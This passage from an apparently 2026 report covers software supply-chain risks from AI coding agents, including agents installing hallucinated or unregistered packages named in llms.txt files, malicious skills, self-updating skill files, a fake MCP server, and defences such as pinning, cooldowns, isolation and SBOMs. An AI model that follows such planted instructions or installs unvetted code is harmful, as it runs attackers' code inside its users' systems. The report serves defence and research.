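People do install such packages. In 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and published a harmless package under `huggingface-cli`, a nonexistent package name the models had repeatedly suggested. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some were probably automated copies, but a package that no real project required would normally get far fewer downloads.

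### Names that agents copy from official documentation

An agent can also install the wrong package by following instructions correctly. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI agents and often contains installation commands. In August 2026 researchers at Pandex reported the results of checking the names in such files.

Researchers looked at 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of them, about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* puts the number of bad references at 237, about two per affected site. The two outlets give 8,265 and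 8,565 as the number of files checked, so one figure is presumably a misprint. The causes included typing errors, renamed or abandoned packages, expired domains and documentation in which an AI had invented a name.

The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except contact them when installed. According to the Japanese news report *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026), a test package ran within four minutes in an environment said to be inside a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more installations followed. The researchers named Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents responsible.

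This shows that agents inside large companies ran code from people those companies had never heard of. It doesn't show how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many read the same files and installed nothing. The identification of particular companies and agents is stronger evidence than the speed, which could come from security services that automatically run new packages to see how they behave.

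Nobody in this chain chose the package that ran. The site's owner meant to name a different package or had forgotten about the instruction. The company had allowed an agent to run installation commands, probably with well-known packages in mind. A rule that agents may install only what official documentation recommends would not have helped, because that documentation contained the bad names.

Some site owners may not know that they publish an llms.txt file. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 hosting companies with an llms.txt file and reports that none had a control to detect changes to it. "None" may be too strong, because an outsider can check whether a file has a signature but can't easily see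 a company's internal monitoring.

Tom's Hardware reports that Pandex found one case in which attackers had already used the method with real malware. Checking public malware records can catch some packages of this kind. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026) describes `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, an npm package that imitates tools for the login service Clerk. It contained no working code, only install scripts that sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. An automated analysis flagged it on 24 July 2026, so an agent that looked up each new package name in the database before installing would have found it from late July onwards. npm version 12, which skips unapproved install scripts, would also have stopped it from sending anything.

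### Skills and MCP servers that agents load while working

A package usually enters a program before the program runs, while a skill can enter in the middle of a task. The agent typically starts with a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions only when a request seems to match. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools when they connect, and it can offer a different list later. No resolver works out in advance what the agent will need, so dependencies may differ from one session to the next even if the agent program is the same.

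Public collections of skills contain many that are malicious or vulnerable. Early in 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious, about 12%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. A vulnerability may be just a careless instruction, so the second figure doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious. Both figures are shares of the skills examined, not of skills in use. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another group of malicious skills, which included two programs for stealing information from Macs.

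Automated reviews of skills can be hard to interpret. One audit page, skills.sh's *clerk-auth* (2026), marks a skill for using Clerk as "Fail", with a high-severity malware alert, but the explanation under the alert describes the document as benign and reports no hidden malicious actions. The stated confidence is 29%. A program that read only the verdict would block the skill, although a person who read the explanation would probably allow it. After a few results like this, people may start to ignore even correct verdicts.

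Even a sound review covers only the version that the reviewer read. uniqueviolation's *skill.md is an unsigned binary* describes an installation pattern in which the computer downloads a new copy of a skill from a website every five minutes. An agent could therefore be following different instructions five minutes after a reviewer approved the skill. Whoever controlled the website could change what every such agent did without needing access to any user's computer. The essay has no data on how common this pattern is.

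Plugins have the same weakness in a more familiar form. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised an OpenClaw plugin from MemTensor, which makes software that gives agents long-term memory. The compromised release installed programs that stole developers' secrets. Users' reasons for choosing the plugin, even if good, didn't apply to the new release.

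An MCP server can also be installed without the user choosing it. The Russian news report *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a self-spreading program on npm that steals developers' keys and reaches Claude, Cursor and VS Code through a fake MCP server. The fake server then looks like another tool the developer has set up.

Different records would have shown each of these components, and the approvals behind them also differ.

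| Component | Record that could have shown it | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, from Cline 2.3.0 | npm's list of packages installed for the whole machine | Nobody; developers had approved Cline |
| A package named in an llms.txt file | The agent's session log, the package manager's log and any change to the lock file | Perhaps nobody; someone had let the agent run installation commands |
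| The malicious Claude Code extension | The editor's extension list, with version numbers | Users who had chosen Claude Code, not this release |
| A skill that keeps downloading itself | Checksums of the skill's text, taken at review and again later | A reviewer, for an earlier text |
| MemTensor's plugin | OpenClaw's plugin list, with version numbers | Users, probably for an earlier release |
| The fake MCP server | The agent's configuration file, compared with an older copy | Nobody |

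Most of these records are on the developer's machine, where malware could alter them, so an organisation needs copies elsewhere. The session log is the most useful record for packages an agent picked, because it can show where the agent found the name. A lock file would show the new package but not whether its name came from a developer, a web page or the model's memory. Session logs may also contain passwords and tenants' details, so the organisation has to decide who can read them and how long to keep them.

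### Whether people read what they approve

Coding agents commonly ask before running a command that installs software. This seems to provide the missing decision point, because a named person can refuse a specific request. The approval's usefulness depends on whether that person reads the request and whether it includes the information they need to decide.

Older evidence on similar prompts is discouraging. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied people installing apps on phones that listed each app's permissions before installation. Only 17% paid attention to the list during an installation, and 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Developers know more about commands than phone users did about permissions, but they also see far more requests in a day.

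Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would mix a few clearly bad requests in with ordinary ones and count how many people refused them. No published study seems to have done this with coding agents and package installations. Still, someone who has approved fourteen requests in a row is probably not examining the fifteenth very closely.

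Reading install prompts carefully would not always have helped. A prompt to install Cline on 17 February would have shown the word "cline" and nothing about OpenClaw. A prompt to install a package from an llms.txt file would have shown a plausible name that matched the official instructions. To find a reason to refuse, developers would have had to research each package first, and most are unwilling to spend that long on a routine command.

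It would help if agents asked for approval less often and gave more information when they did. Suppose the association's agent runs 200 commands in a week. Twelve of them install packages, but ten of those only reinstall versions already in the project's lock file, which someone has accepted before, so the agent could run them without asking. For the other two, the prompt could show that the package is new to the project, when it was first released, whether it has install scripts and where the agent found its name. A developer might actually read two such prompts a week, and would then easily notice a package that was published yesterday and whose name came from the model's memory.

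The same approach works for skills and MCP servers if the approval applies to a particular version. The association could store a checksum of each skill's files and have the agent stop when the text changes. The reviewer could then look at only the changed lines. With a remote MCP server there is no file to check, but the agent can save the list of tools and their descriptions and ask for approval again if the list grows. This would not detect a server that changed its behavior but kept the same descriptions.

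### Allowlists and isolation

An allowlist lets an agent take certain actions without asking, and how much it permits depends on how specific its entries are. An entry for `npm install` permits every package in the registry, including any added later. An entry for a package name permits every future release of that package. An entry for an exact version and checksum permits only what someone has examined, but it needs constant updating, and an administrator who tires of this may eventually replace it with a broader one.

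Commands that don't look like installations can also install software. A project's test command, for example, may run a script that the agent has just edited, and that script can install anything. A list of permitted commands is therefore a poor boundary unless something outside the agent enforces it.

Isolation restricts an agent from outside by running it in a container or similar environment that limits which files it can reach and which servers it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits whether or not anyone reads a prompt. Anthropic reported in 2025 that isolating Claude Code in this way reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, but fewer prompts should leave people more attention for the ones that remain.

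If the association's developer had installed Cline 2.3.0 inside a temporary container, OpenClaw would have been installed there too and deleted along with the container. Pandex's packages would still have run in an isolated environment that could reach the package registry. But if that environment could reach only the registry, the packages could not have contacted the researchers, and the network log would have recorded the blocked attempt.

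An agent becomes harder to isolate as it takes on more useful work. An agent that only edits code can work without passwords or access to tenants' records, but one that publishes releases needs a publishing token, which anything it installs in the same environment may be able to read. The association could have the agent prepare a release in one environment and let a separate system, which installs nothing new, publish it after a person has reviewed the changes. For a developer who runs an agent directly on a laptop, with e-mail and the company's cloud credentials open in other windows, moving the agent into a container would probably help more than adding another permission prompt.

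## Limiting what can arrive and responding when something has

Isolation limits what a package can do after an agent has installed it. An organisation can also restrict which packages reach its machines, whoever or whatever requests them. Most of these restrictions exist to keep out malware, so a legitimate package with an unwanted model may pass through them. The table compares how five of these restrictions would handle three cases: the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, the Cline release that installed OpenClaw, and text-tidy 2.4, the invented release that brought a language model into the housing association's repairs program.

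| Control | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Cline 2.3.0 | text-tidy 2.4 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with checksums | Stops it | Stops it | Holds it back until someone updates | Someone has to make every update |
| Waiting some days | Stops it | Depends on the package manager | Delays it | Fixes arrive later |
| Blocking install scripts | No effect | Installs Cline without OpenClaw | No effect | Some legitimate packages break |
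| Private registry with approved versions | Stops it | Stops it | Holds it back until someone approves it | Someone has to review each version |
| Publishing only from a verified build | Blocks an upload with a stolen key | Blocks an upload with a stolen key | No effect | Only the package's maintainers can set it up |

### Pinning, approved lists and install scripts

Pinning a package means requiring one exact version of it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, recommends also adding a checksum, as in `litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:…`. Mozilla.ai makes a competitor to LiteLLM.

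With the option `--require-hashes`, pip rejects any archive that doesn't match its checksum, and it stops the whole installation if any package lacks one, including a transitive dependency. If text-tidy 2.4 required mini-summary, the installation would fail until someone added a line for mini-summary, with its checksum, to the requirements file. That gives the association a chance to decide whether to accept the package, but only if a person adds the line. Many teams use a tool that regenerates the file and adds the line automatically.

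Pinning also protects against dependencies that become malicious after a review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration from January 2026 by the security company SafeDep. A skill's script names a package but no version, and the package is harmless or doesn't exist when a reviewer reads the script. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, which the script downloads the next time it runs. The paper points out that no reviewer could have detected the attack beforehand, but specifying an exact version would have prevented it with almost no effort.

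A private registry is an organisation's own package server, which supplies only packages the organisation has approved. It covers every project and every agent if the network blocks the public registries. A package name that an agent invented would fail to install. Reviewing packages takes the most work. If each of the rent program's 14 packages published one release a month, the association would have 168 releases a year to review for one small program. Agents add to this work. Bloom Security, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, estimates that agents can install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Many of those are probably repeat installations of the same versions, and each version needs only one approval.

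Blocking install scripts takes less effort, and npm has done it by default since version 12. With scripts blocked, developers who installed Cline 2.3.0 would have had a working copy of Cline and no OpenClaw. But Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* warns that blocking scripts breaks packages that need to compile or download something, and does not stop malicious code that runs later. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a dependency that npm fetched directly from a Git repository could also execute code with scripts turned off, by changing which program npm ran as Git. GitHub added a setting to refuse such dependencies, but at launch the default still allowed them.

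### Waiting before accepting a release

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a set number of days. This might help because automatic updates can bring in a malicious release within minutes. Attackers uploaded a malicious version of axios, a very popular npm package, at 00:20 on 31 March 2026, and GitHub's update bot Dependabot put it into a public project five minutes later. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* counts at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version.

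Nesbitt (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. The next table applies three waiting periods to more recent releases and one much older package. The times for axios and Nx, a tool for building software, come from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*.

| Malicious release | Time available | One day | Three days | Seven days |
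|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | About 45 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 43 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| axios, March 2026 | A few hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline, February 2026 | 8 hours until deprecation, but not removed then | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
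| A stealer of Amazon credentials on PyPI, 2021 to 2024 | About 44 months | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

A one-day wait would have been enough for the first five, but those were popular packages, in which malware tends to be discovered quickly. The credential stealer, an example from *CHASE* (2026), had 37,100 downloads in 44 months, or about 840 a month, whereas LiteLLM gets roughly twice that monthly number every minute. For obscure packages, a longer wait is safer but still may not be long enough. Any such list also leaves out undiscovered attacks.

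Cline's row is uncertain because npm kept the malicious release, version 2.3.0, available after the maintainers had deprecated it. That version became one day old at 3:26 a.m. on 18 February, and the clean version 2.4.0 reached the same age at 11:23 a.m. During those eight hours, a package manager with a one-day wait that checked only age would have chosen the malicious release. With a seven-day wait, the same gap falls on 24 February. A package manager that also avoids deprecated releases would have picked an older, safe version.

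Waiting also delays security fixes. If the packages in the repairs program published 20 security fixes in a year, a one-day wait would leave known holes open for an extra 20 days in total, a three-day wait for 60 and a seven-day wait for 140. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable npm version and the public advisory. A seven-day wait would add only 0.3% to that, but the added days would come just after the advisory, when the danger is greatest because attackers can read it too.

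Dependabot exempts security fixes from the wait, which avoids most of this drawback. The exemption applies only if somebody has published an advisory, so a fix that maintainers release without one still has to wait. As Datadog notes, waiting also does not protect against accidental vulnerabilities, which can sit in a package for years. It does not keep out unwanted AI either. Text-tidy 2.4 contains no malware, so nobody would withdraw it, and it would install as usual after seven days.

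Few projects delayed updates while doing so was optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) had set a delay by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common setting, at 64% of the general delays, and no project had dropped the feature entirely. One further project had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its file seemed to set a four-day delay but had no effect. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default, which has probably affected far more projects than voluntary adoption did.

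That default covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. When a developer or agent runs an installation command, the wait must be set in the package manager, which npm, pip and uv now support. A machine-wide setting in uv could have stopped the installation on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. Editor extensions get much less protection. According to Nesbitt, VS Code delays their automatic updates by two hours and exempts trusted publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Nesbitt's survey covers no model registries, so weights that a program downloads on first use may arrive with no delay.

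### Someone has to install it first

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people install the release, get attacked and report it. The LiteLLM case supports this, because the malware was discovered when it froze a laptop that had installed it within minutes of its release. If everyone had waited seven days, the malware might have gone unnoticed until the seventh day and then frozen many laptops.

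However, a harmful release can sometimes be discovered before it harms anyone. Security companies scan new packages automatically, and delaying installation gives them time to report what they find. Paterson accepts that these scanners are improving and proposes that the registry impose the delay instead. A new release would enter an upload queue, where scanners, maintainers and volunteer testers could examine it before anyone could install it normally. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who never change a setting, and running `pip install` outside a project could not bypass it.

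A registry would need staff to let urgent fixes through a queue, and Paterson suggests funding this by charging companies for faster reviews. npm has taken a smaller step by letting package maintainers stage a release, which means uploading it for later approval. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. But InfoQ (2026) points out that staging is optional and maintainers have adopted it unevenly.

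insanitybit (2025) makes a different criticism, that waiting distracts from the underlying problems of stolen credentials and package managers with too much access, both of which have had solutions for decades. Fixing those would indeed help more. Until maintainers everywhere have done so, an organisation that depends on their packages can still set a wait in an afternoon. A three-day wait with an exemption for security fixes costs little, and seven days suits packages with few users.

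### Trusted publishing and its flaw

The attackers behind the March LiteLLM releases and the Cline release used stolen publishing credentials. Trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, removes the need for these long-lived credentials. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file (a script for an automated build) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. Each release also carries provenance, a signed record of its source and build environment (GitHub, 2025).

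In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed that attackers could have taken over packages through this feature without stealing anything. Suppose the maintainers of proof-reader had told npm to trust the repository `oakdesk/proof-reader` and later renamed their account. The old name would have become free, and a stranger could have registered it, added a workflow file with the right name and published a new version of proof-reader. GitHub's tokens included permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm did not check them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid provenance record, which named the attacker's repository.

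Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the flaw affects only packages whose trusted repository has never published a version to npm. This could happen if maintainers set up trusted publishing but kept releasing with an older method. Bloom researcher Golan Myers told Zorz that it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

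GitHub confirmed Bloom's report on 9 June, three days after receiving it, and announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the maintainers publish with it within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement did not make clear whether this also applies to configurations already used to publish before the change. Those were probably safe, since Myers describes npm as no longer relying on the name after the first release.

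A more lasting weakness is that a verified build can produce malware if an attacker gets into the build. This happened at least three times in the summer and late spring of 2026:

- In May, attackers planted code in a cache that the JavaScript project TanStack later used for a release. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for build provenance, explains that the code read the publishing token from the build machine's memory.
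- On 1 June, an attacker with a maintainer's account published more than 30 Red Hat packages through a counterfeit workflow. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they passed every trust check, including provenance.
- On 4 August, malicious versions of keyv and two related packages came out through the project's real publishing system with valid signatures, according to Raj (2026). They ran through an install script, so npm 12 would have skipped the malware.

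Mozilla.ai's guide says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is true of stolen long-lived keys but not of malicious releases in general. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends that small teams with security-critical packages instead publish from their own computers with a strong login, because an automated build has more parts that can go wrong. Provenance gives people who install packages good evidence of where a release was built, but they need other controls for what is in it.

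### Responding to a bad release

Suppose a security company reports one Tuesday morning that model-gateway 1.9 steals credentials. The association's rent program uses model-gateway through letter-maker and proof-reader.

Staff should first search the inventory for the package and version. The SBOM for the rent program lists 1.8, which is safe, but the inventory of developers' machines shows the bad version, 1.9, on one laptop, where an MCP server brought it in. Staff should also search build logs, the private registry and the caches of tools such as uvx, since a machine may have held the bad version for only an hour. Recording when each copy arrived also helps.

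Next, staff establish what the component could do. For malware, they check whether its code ran. If the evidence is unclear, it is safer to assume it did. For an unwanted AI feature, they check whether it was callable, running or authorised to act. They should disconnect the laptop and save its logs and list of running processes before deleting anything.

Removal has to include whatever the package installed, such as OpenClaw in the Cline case. Wiping the laptop and rebuilding it from a clean copy is often quicker than proving that nothing remains.

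Staff then replace every credential that the malware could have read, such as cloud keys, database passwords and keys for hosted models. UpGuard gives similar advice about Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading npm program. It published victims' secrets in new public repositories under their own GitHub accounts, so unfamiliar repositories are worth looking for too. Staff should revoke the old keys at once, even before the laptop is clean, because attackers were testing credentials from October's LiteLLM release within hours. The new keys must stay off the laptop until it is clean. Staff should also check that each old key now fails, since Cline's maintainers missed one.

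Finally, they make sure that model-gateway 1.9 cannot return. Someone has to change the version constraint or editor setting that brought it in, delete any copy in the private registry and block that version there. They can then restart the laptop, open the editor, rebuild the rent program from scratch and search again. Another search a week later might catch a machine that was switched off on Tuesday.

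An AI feature, unlike malware, may not have stolen any keys, but it may have made decisions that need to be undone. After turning off the model in the repairs program, the association would need to withdraw the model's permission to close requests, and reopen those it had wrongly closed since July.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long organisations take to find out whether they are affected. CISA says SBOMs significantly improve response times but gives no figure. The FutureSearch engineer found the malware 42 minutes after installation, but that was on a single laptop that had already frozen. An organisation can measure its own time by picking a package two or three levels down the dependency tree of one of its programs and timing a drill in which staff list every machine that has it.

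### Matching advisories to AI components

A security advisory names a component, the affected versions and usually the version with the fix. A program can match the advisory to an SBOM automatically only if both use the same identifier. In Package-URL, a common scheme, the malicious LiteLLM release is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8`. The program compares this identifier with each SBOM entry and lists the products that contain the release. A supplier can then publish a notice in the VEX format stating whether its product is actually affected. The maintainers of letter-maker could report, for instance, that their code never calls a vulnerable function in model-gateway, which would save the association an urgent update.

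Matching works less well when an attack spreads faster than people can list the affected packages. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) is a single notice for the whole Shai-Hulud campaign, and it put the number of affected packages at more than 500 and rising. A matching program needs an entry for each affected package and version. As entries are added, an inventory that had no matches on Monday may have one on Wednesday.

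This system can handle some problems with models, including the fault in mini-summary, since the model comes inside a package and the maintainers can list the versions before 1.3 as affected. Package-URL also has a form for models on Hugging Face, and a checksum can identify a particular weights file, such as the embedding model in the association's help-desk product. But if the fault came from broad-reader, the model that mini-summary descends from, an advisory about broad-reader would match mini-summary's entry only if the SBOM recorded the ancestor and the program searched for it.

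Hosted models are harder to track. When Plainreply introduced a new model that closed tickets by mistake, every entry in the help-desk product's record stayed the same. An advisory could give the dates when the faulty model was in use, but the association's record has no field that a program could match against those dates.

It is also often unclear whether anyone should issue an advisory. A security hole in a package is there for every user, but a model's behaviour may be a problem only for some. Treating similar tickets as duplicates may suit a shop that gets the same complaint fifty times but fail a landlord whose tenants have separate boilers. The behaviour may appear in one answer in a hundred, and a new version may make it rarer without removing it, so versions can't be sorted cleanly into affected and fixed. Plainreply might reasonably decide it has nothing to report.

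The association can write its own notice instead, with the model's name, the supplier, the dates, an example ticket and the resulting harm. Staff can search the inventory for every other product that uses plainreply-large and run the example ticket through each one. They can also send the notice to the help-desk vendor, which may have other customers with the same problem.

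## Deciding who is responsible when nobody decided to deploy

A notice about a faulty model is only useful if someone who receives it has to act on it. Laws on software and AI assign duties by role, such as the seller of a product or someone who uses it at work. A company can take on one of these roles without choosing any AI, but many of the duties rely on documents that someone would write when choosing it.

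### An invoicing product with a new language model

Suppose Tallysheet, an invented company of twelve people, sells an invoicing program that customers install on their own servers. A housing association uses it to bill tenants for service charges, and both organisations are in the EU. Tallysheet's developers list bill-format, an open-source library that lays out invoices, as a dependency. A routine update to bill-format brings in pay-notes, an open-source package with a small language model that rewrites payment reminders to sound friendlier. The feature is on by default, and Tallysheet ships it without noticing. One tenant gets a reminder offering payment in instalments, which the association has never allowed.

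Under the EU AI Act, a provider is broadly anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark". That probably makes Tallysheet the provider, though it could argue that it developed an invoicing program and merely accepted an update. The definition contains no test of intention or knowledge, and if ignorance were a defence, companies would have a reason not to check what their updates contain. No court seems to have ruled on a case like this.

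The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except when the use is personal and non-professional. Association staff send the reminders as part of their jobs, so the association fits the definition, although "under its authority" is an odd description of a system the association doesn't know about.

The maintainers of bill-format and pay-notes are component suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help it needs from them. The rule exempts people who publish "components, other than general-purpose AI models" under a free and open-source licence. Tallysheet may therefore be responsible for the model without any right to an explanation from the people who packaged it.

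| Who | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tallysheet | Probably the provider | Manufacturer |
| Housing association | Probably the deployer | Customer, with no duties as a user |
| Unpaid maintainers of bill-format and pay-notes | Component suppliers, exempt from the written agreement | Outside the Act unless they supply the packages commercially |
| Maker of the model that pay-notes adapted | Provider of a general-purpose model, if the model is large and general enough | Depends on whether the maker supplies it commercially |

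If the original model is open, its maker may have few documents to offer, because the Act relaxes the documentation duties for most open general-purpose models.

Tallysheet's duties depend on what the model does. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text have had to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, with a short extension for systems already on sale. The Act exempts help with standard editing. Softening the tone of a reminder might qualify, but adding an offer of instalments probably doesn't.

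The duties would be much heavier if the next release of pay-notes gave each tenant a score for how likely they were to pay on time. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. Whether the score counts depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Tallysheet has written nothing about the score because it doesn't know the score exists. The association could also become a provider, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk is treated as its provider. It might be enough for a member of staff to start using the new column to decide which applicants could afford a tenancy.

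The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amendments do not change who counts as a provider or deployer.

### A bill of materials that may stop one level too early

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires Tallysheet, as the manufacturer, to draw up an SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". Bill-format is a top-level dependency, but pay-notes, the package that contains the language model, is not. Tallysheet's SBOM could therefore meet the minimum without listing pay-notes. The first US baseline had the same gap in 2021, and CISA closed it this July.

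Other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Manufacturers must take care when they build in other people's components, including open-source ones, and must deal with vulnerabilities in components at any depth. Tallysheet can't deal with the deeper vulnerabilities using a list that stops at the first level, so in practice it needs a list that goes further. But these duties concern cybersecurity, and a model that offers tenants instalments may have no security flaw.

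The association might never see the SBOM anyway. The Act lets authorities ask for it but doesn't oblige manufacturers to publish it or send it to customers. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents before then, and could require it to include transitive dependencies.

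The EU's new product liability directive also covers software, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It can make a manufacturer liable for a defective open-source component while exempting the volunteers who wrote it. But it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it wouldn't help with a dispute over an instalment plan.

### US procurement and the duty to know

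A US federal agency buying Tallysheet's product would have more freedom over what to ask suppliers for. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew rules that made suppliers attest that they developed software securely, and left each agency to judge its own risks, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). An agency may still request an SBOM, but no general rule requires it to.

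Medical devices are an exception. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for "cyber devices" have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The agency has indicated that it may refuse to accept applications with a deficient SBOM.

Friedman and Leiserson, who offer a shorter alternative to the G7's list of AIBOM fields, also propose a simpler duty that could start before anyone agrees on fields. Suppliers would have to know what is in their products, be able to answer questions about the risks, and keep track of what they don't know. They could keep this inventory in any format and would not have to hand it over. A similar rule in the payment card industry already requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it.

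Customers could then tell a supplier about a new threat and ask whether it is affected, or ask whether a product contains a particular component. Congress created a duty to answer the second kind of question in 2023, when it required government contractors to certify that they did not use hardware components from three Chinese companies.

Friedman and Leiserson have doubts about their own proposal. Because the inventory stays with the supplier, customers must take the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough. Laws against false claims and breach of contract can deter lying, but only if the requirement is clear, and this one is deliberately vague. They worry that the requirement would give suppliers too little reason to collect and keep the data. Outside certification could help. They would also set a timetable for moving to a full AIBOM. Their draft gives an official 540 days to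 settle the minimum contents and 180 more to put them into procurement rules, almost two years in total.

The draft contract clause has another weakness for AI that nobody chose, because it requires an inventory of the components in "AI systems provided under a given contract". Tallysheet believes it sells an invoicing program, so it would assume the clause didn't apply to it. A clause that covered all software, and required the supplier to state whether any of it contained or called a model, would give Tallysheet a reason to check. This broader clause is the better starting point, even if suppliers' first answers are often wrong.

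### Looking for Claude in the defence supply chain

In 2026, companies across the US defence industry had to answer this kind of question about Anthropic. Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that designation.

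The Pentagon relied on two laws. Under one, the designation covers products with "embedded or incidental" information technology, and the contract clause that applies it passes down to every subcontractor (Mayer Brown, 2026). A call to Claude in a component from a supplier's supplier could therefore affect a contractor.

The Pentagon's first memo on removing Anthropic's products gave 180 days from 6 March, and a second, dated 2 April, moved the end date to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, telling them to report every use of the products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who learned of the dates from that letter had 23 days to search their systems and report what they found.

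Contractors reported through an online form, and many also had to certify their answers to the companies above them in the supply chain. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes certification requests ranging from a single checkbox to a long questionnaire. The questionnaires covered the contractor's own use of Anthropic products, the products it delivered, its suppliers' use, any plans to adopt Anthropic products later, and how long removal would take. Different kinds of evidence can help answer these questions, but none is complete.

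| Question | Where to look | Why the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product call Claude? | Client libraries, access keys and network traffic | A gateway or a cloud reseller may hide the name |
| Does a supplier's product call Claude? | The supplier's own answer | The supplier may not have asked its suppliers |
| Did Claude help write or test the code? | Developers' agent settings, session logs and code history | Finished code has no reliable mark of who wrote it |
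| Do staff use Claude for contract work? | Accounts, invoices and traffic from work machines | Staff may use personal accounts |

The third question caused particular trouble. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, argued that a contractor often cannot tell whether Claude helped produce a given line of code. The groups had an interest in making compliance sound hard, but this point is plausible. Code that a model wrote last year is ordinary code that neither contains nor calls a model, so it is not an AI component, and even a perfect AIBOM would not flag it. Answering a request about how a product was built, as well as what was in it, required records that few companies had reason to keep.

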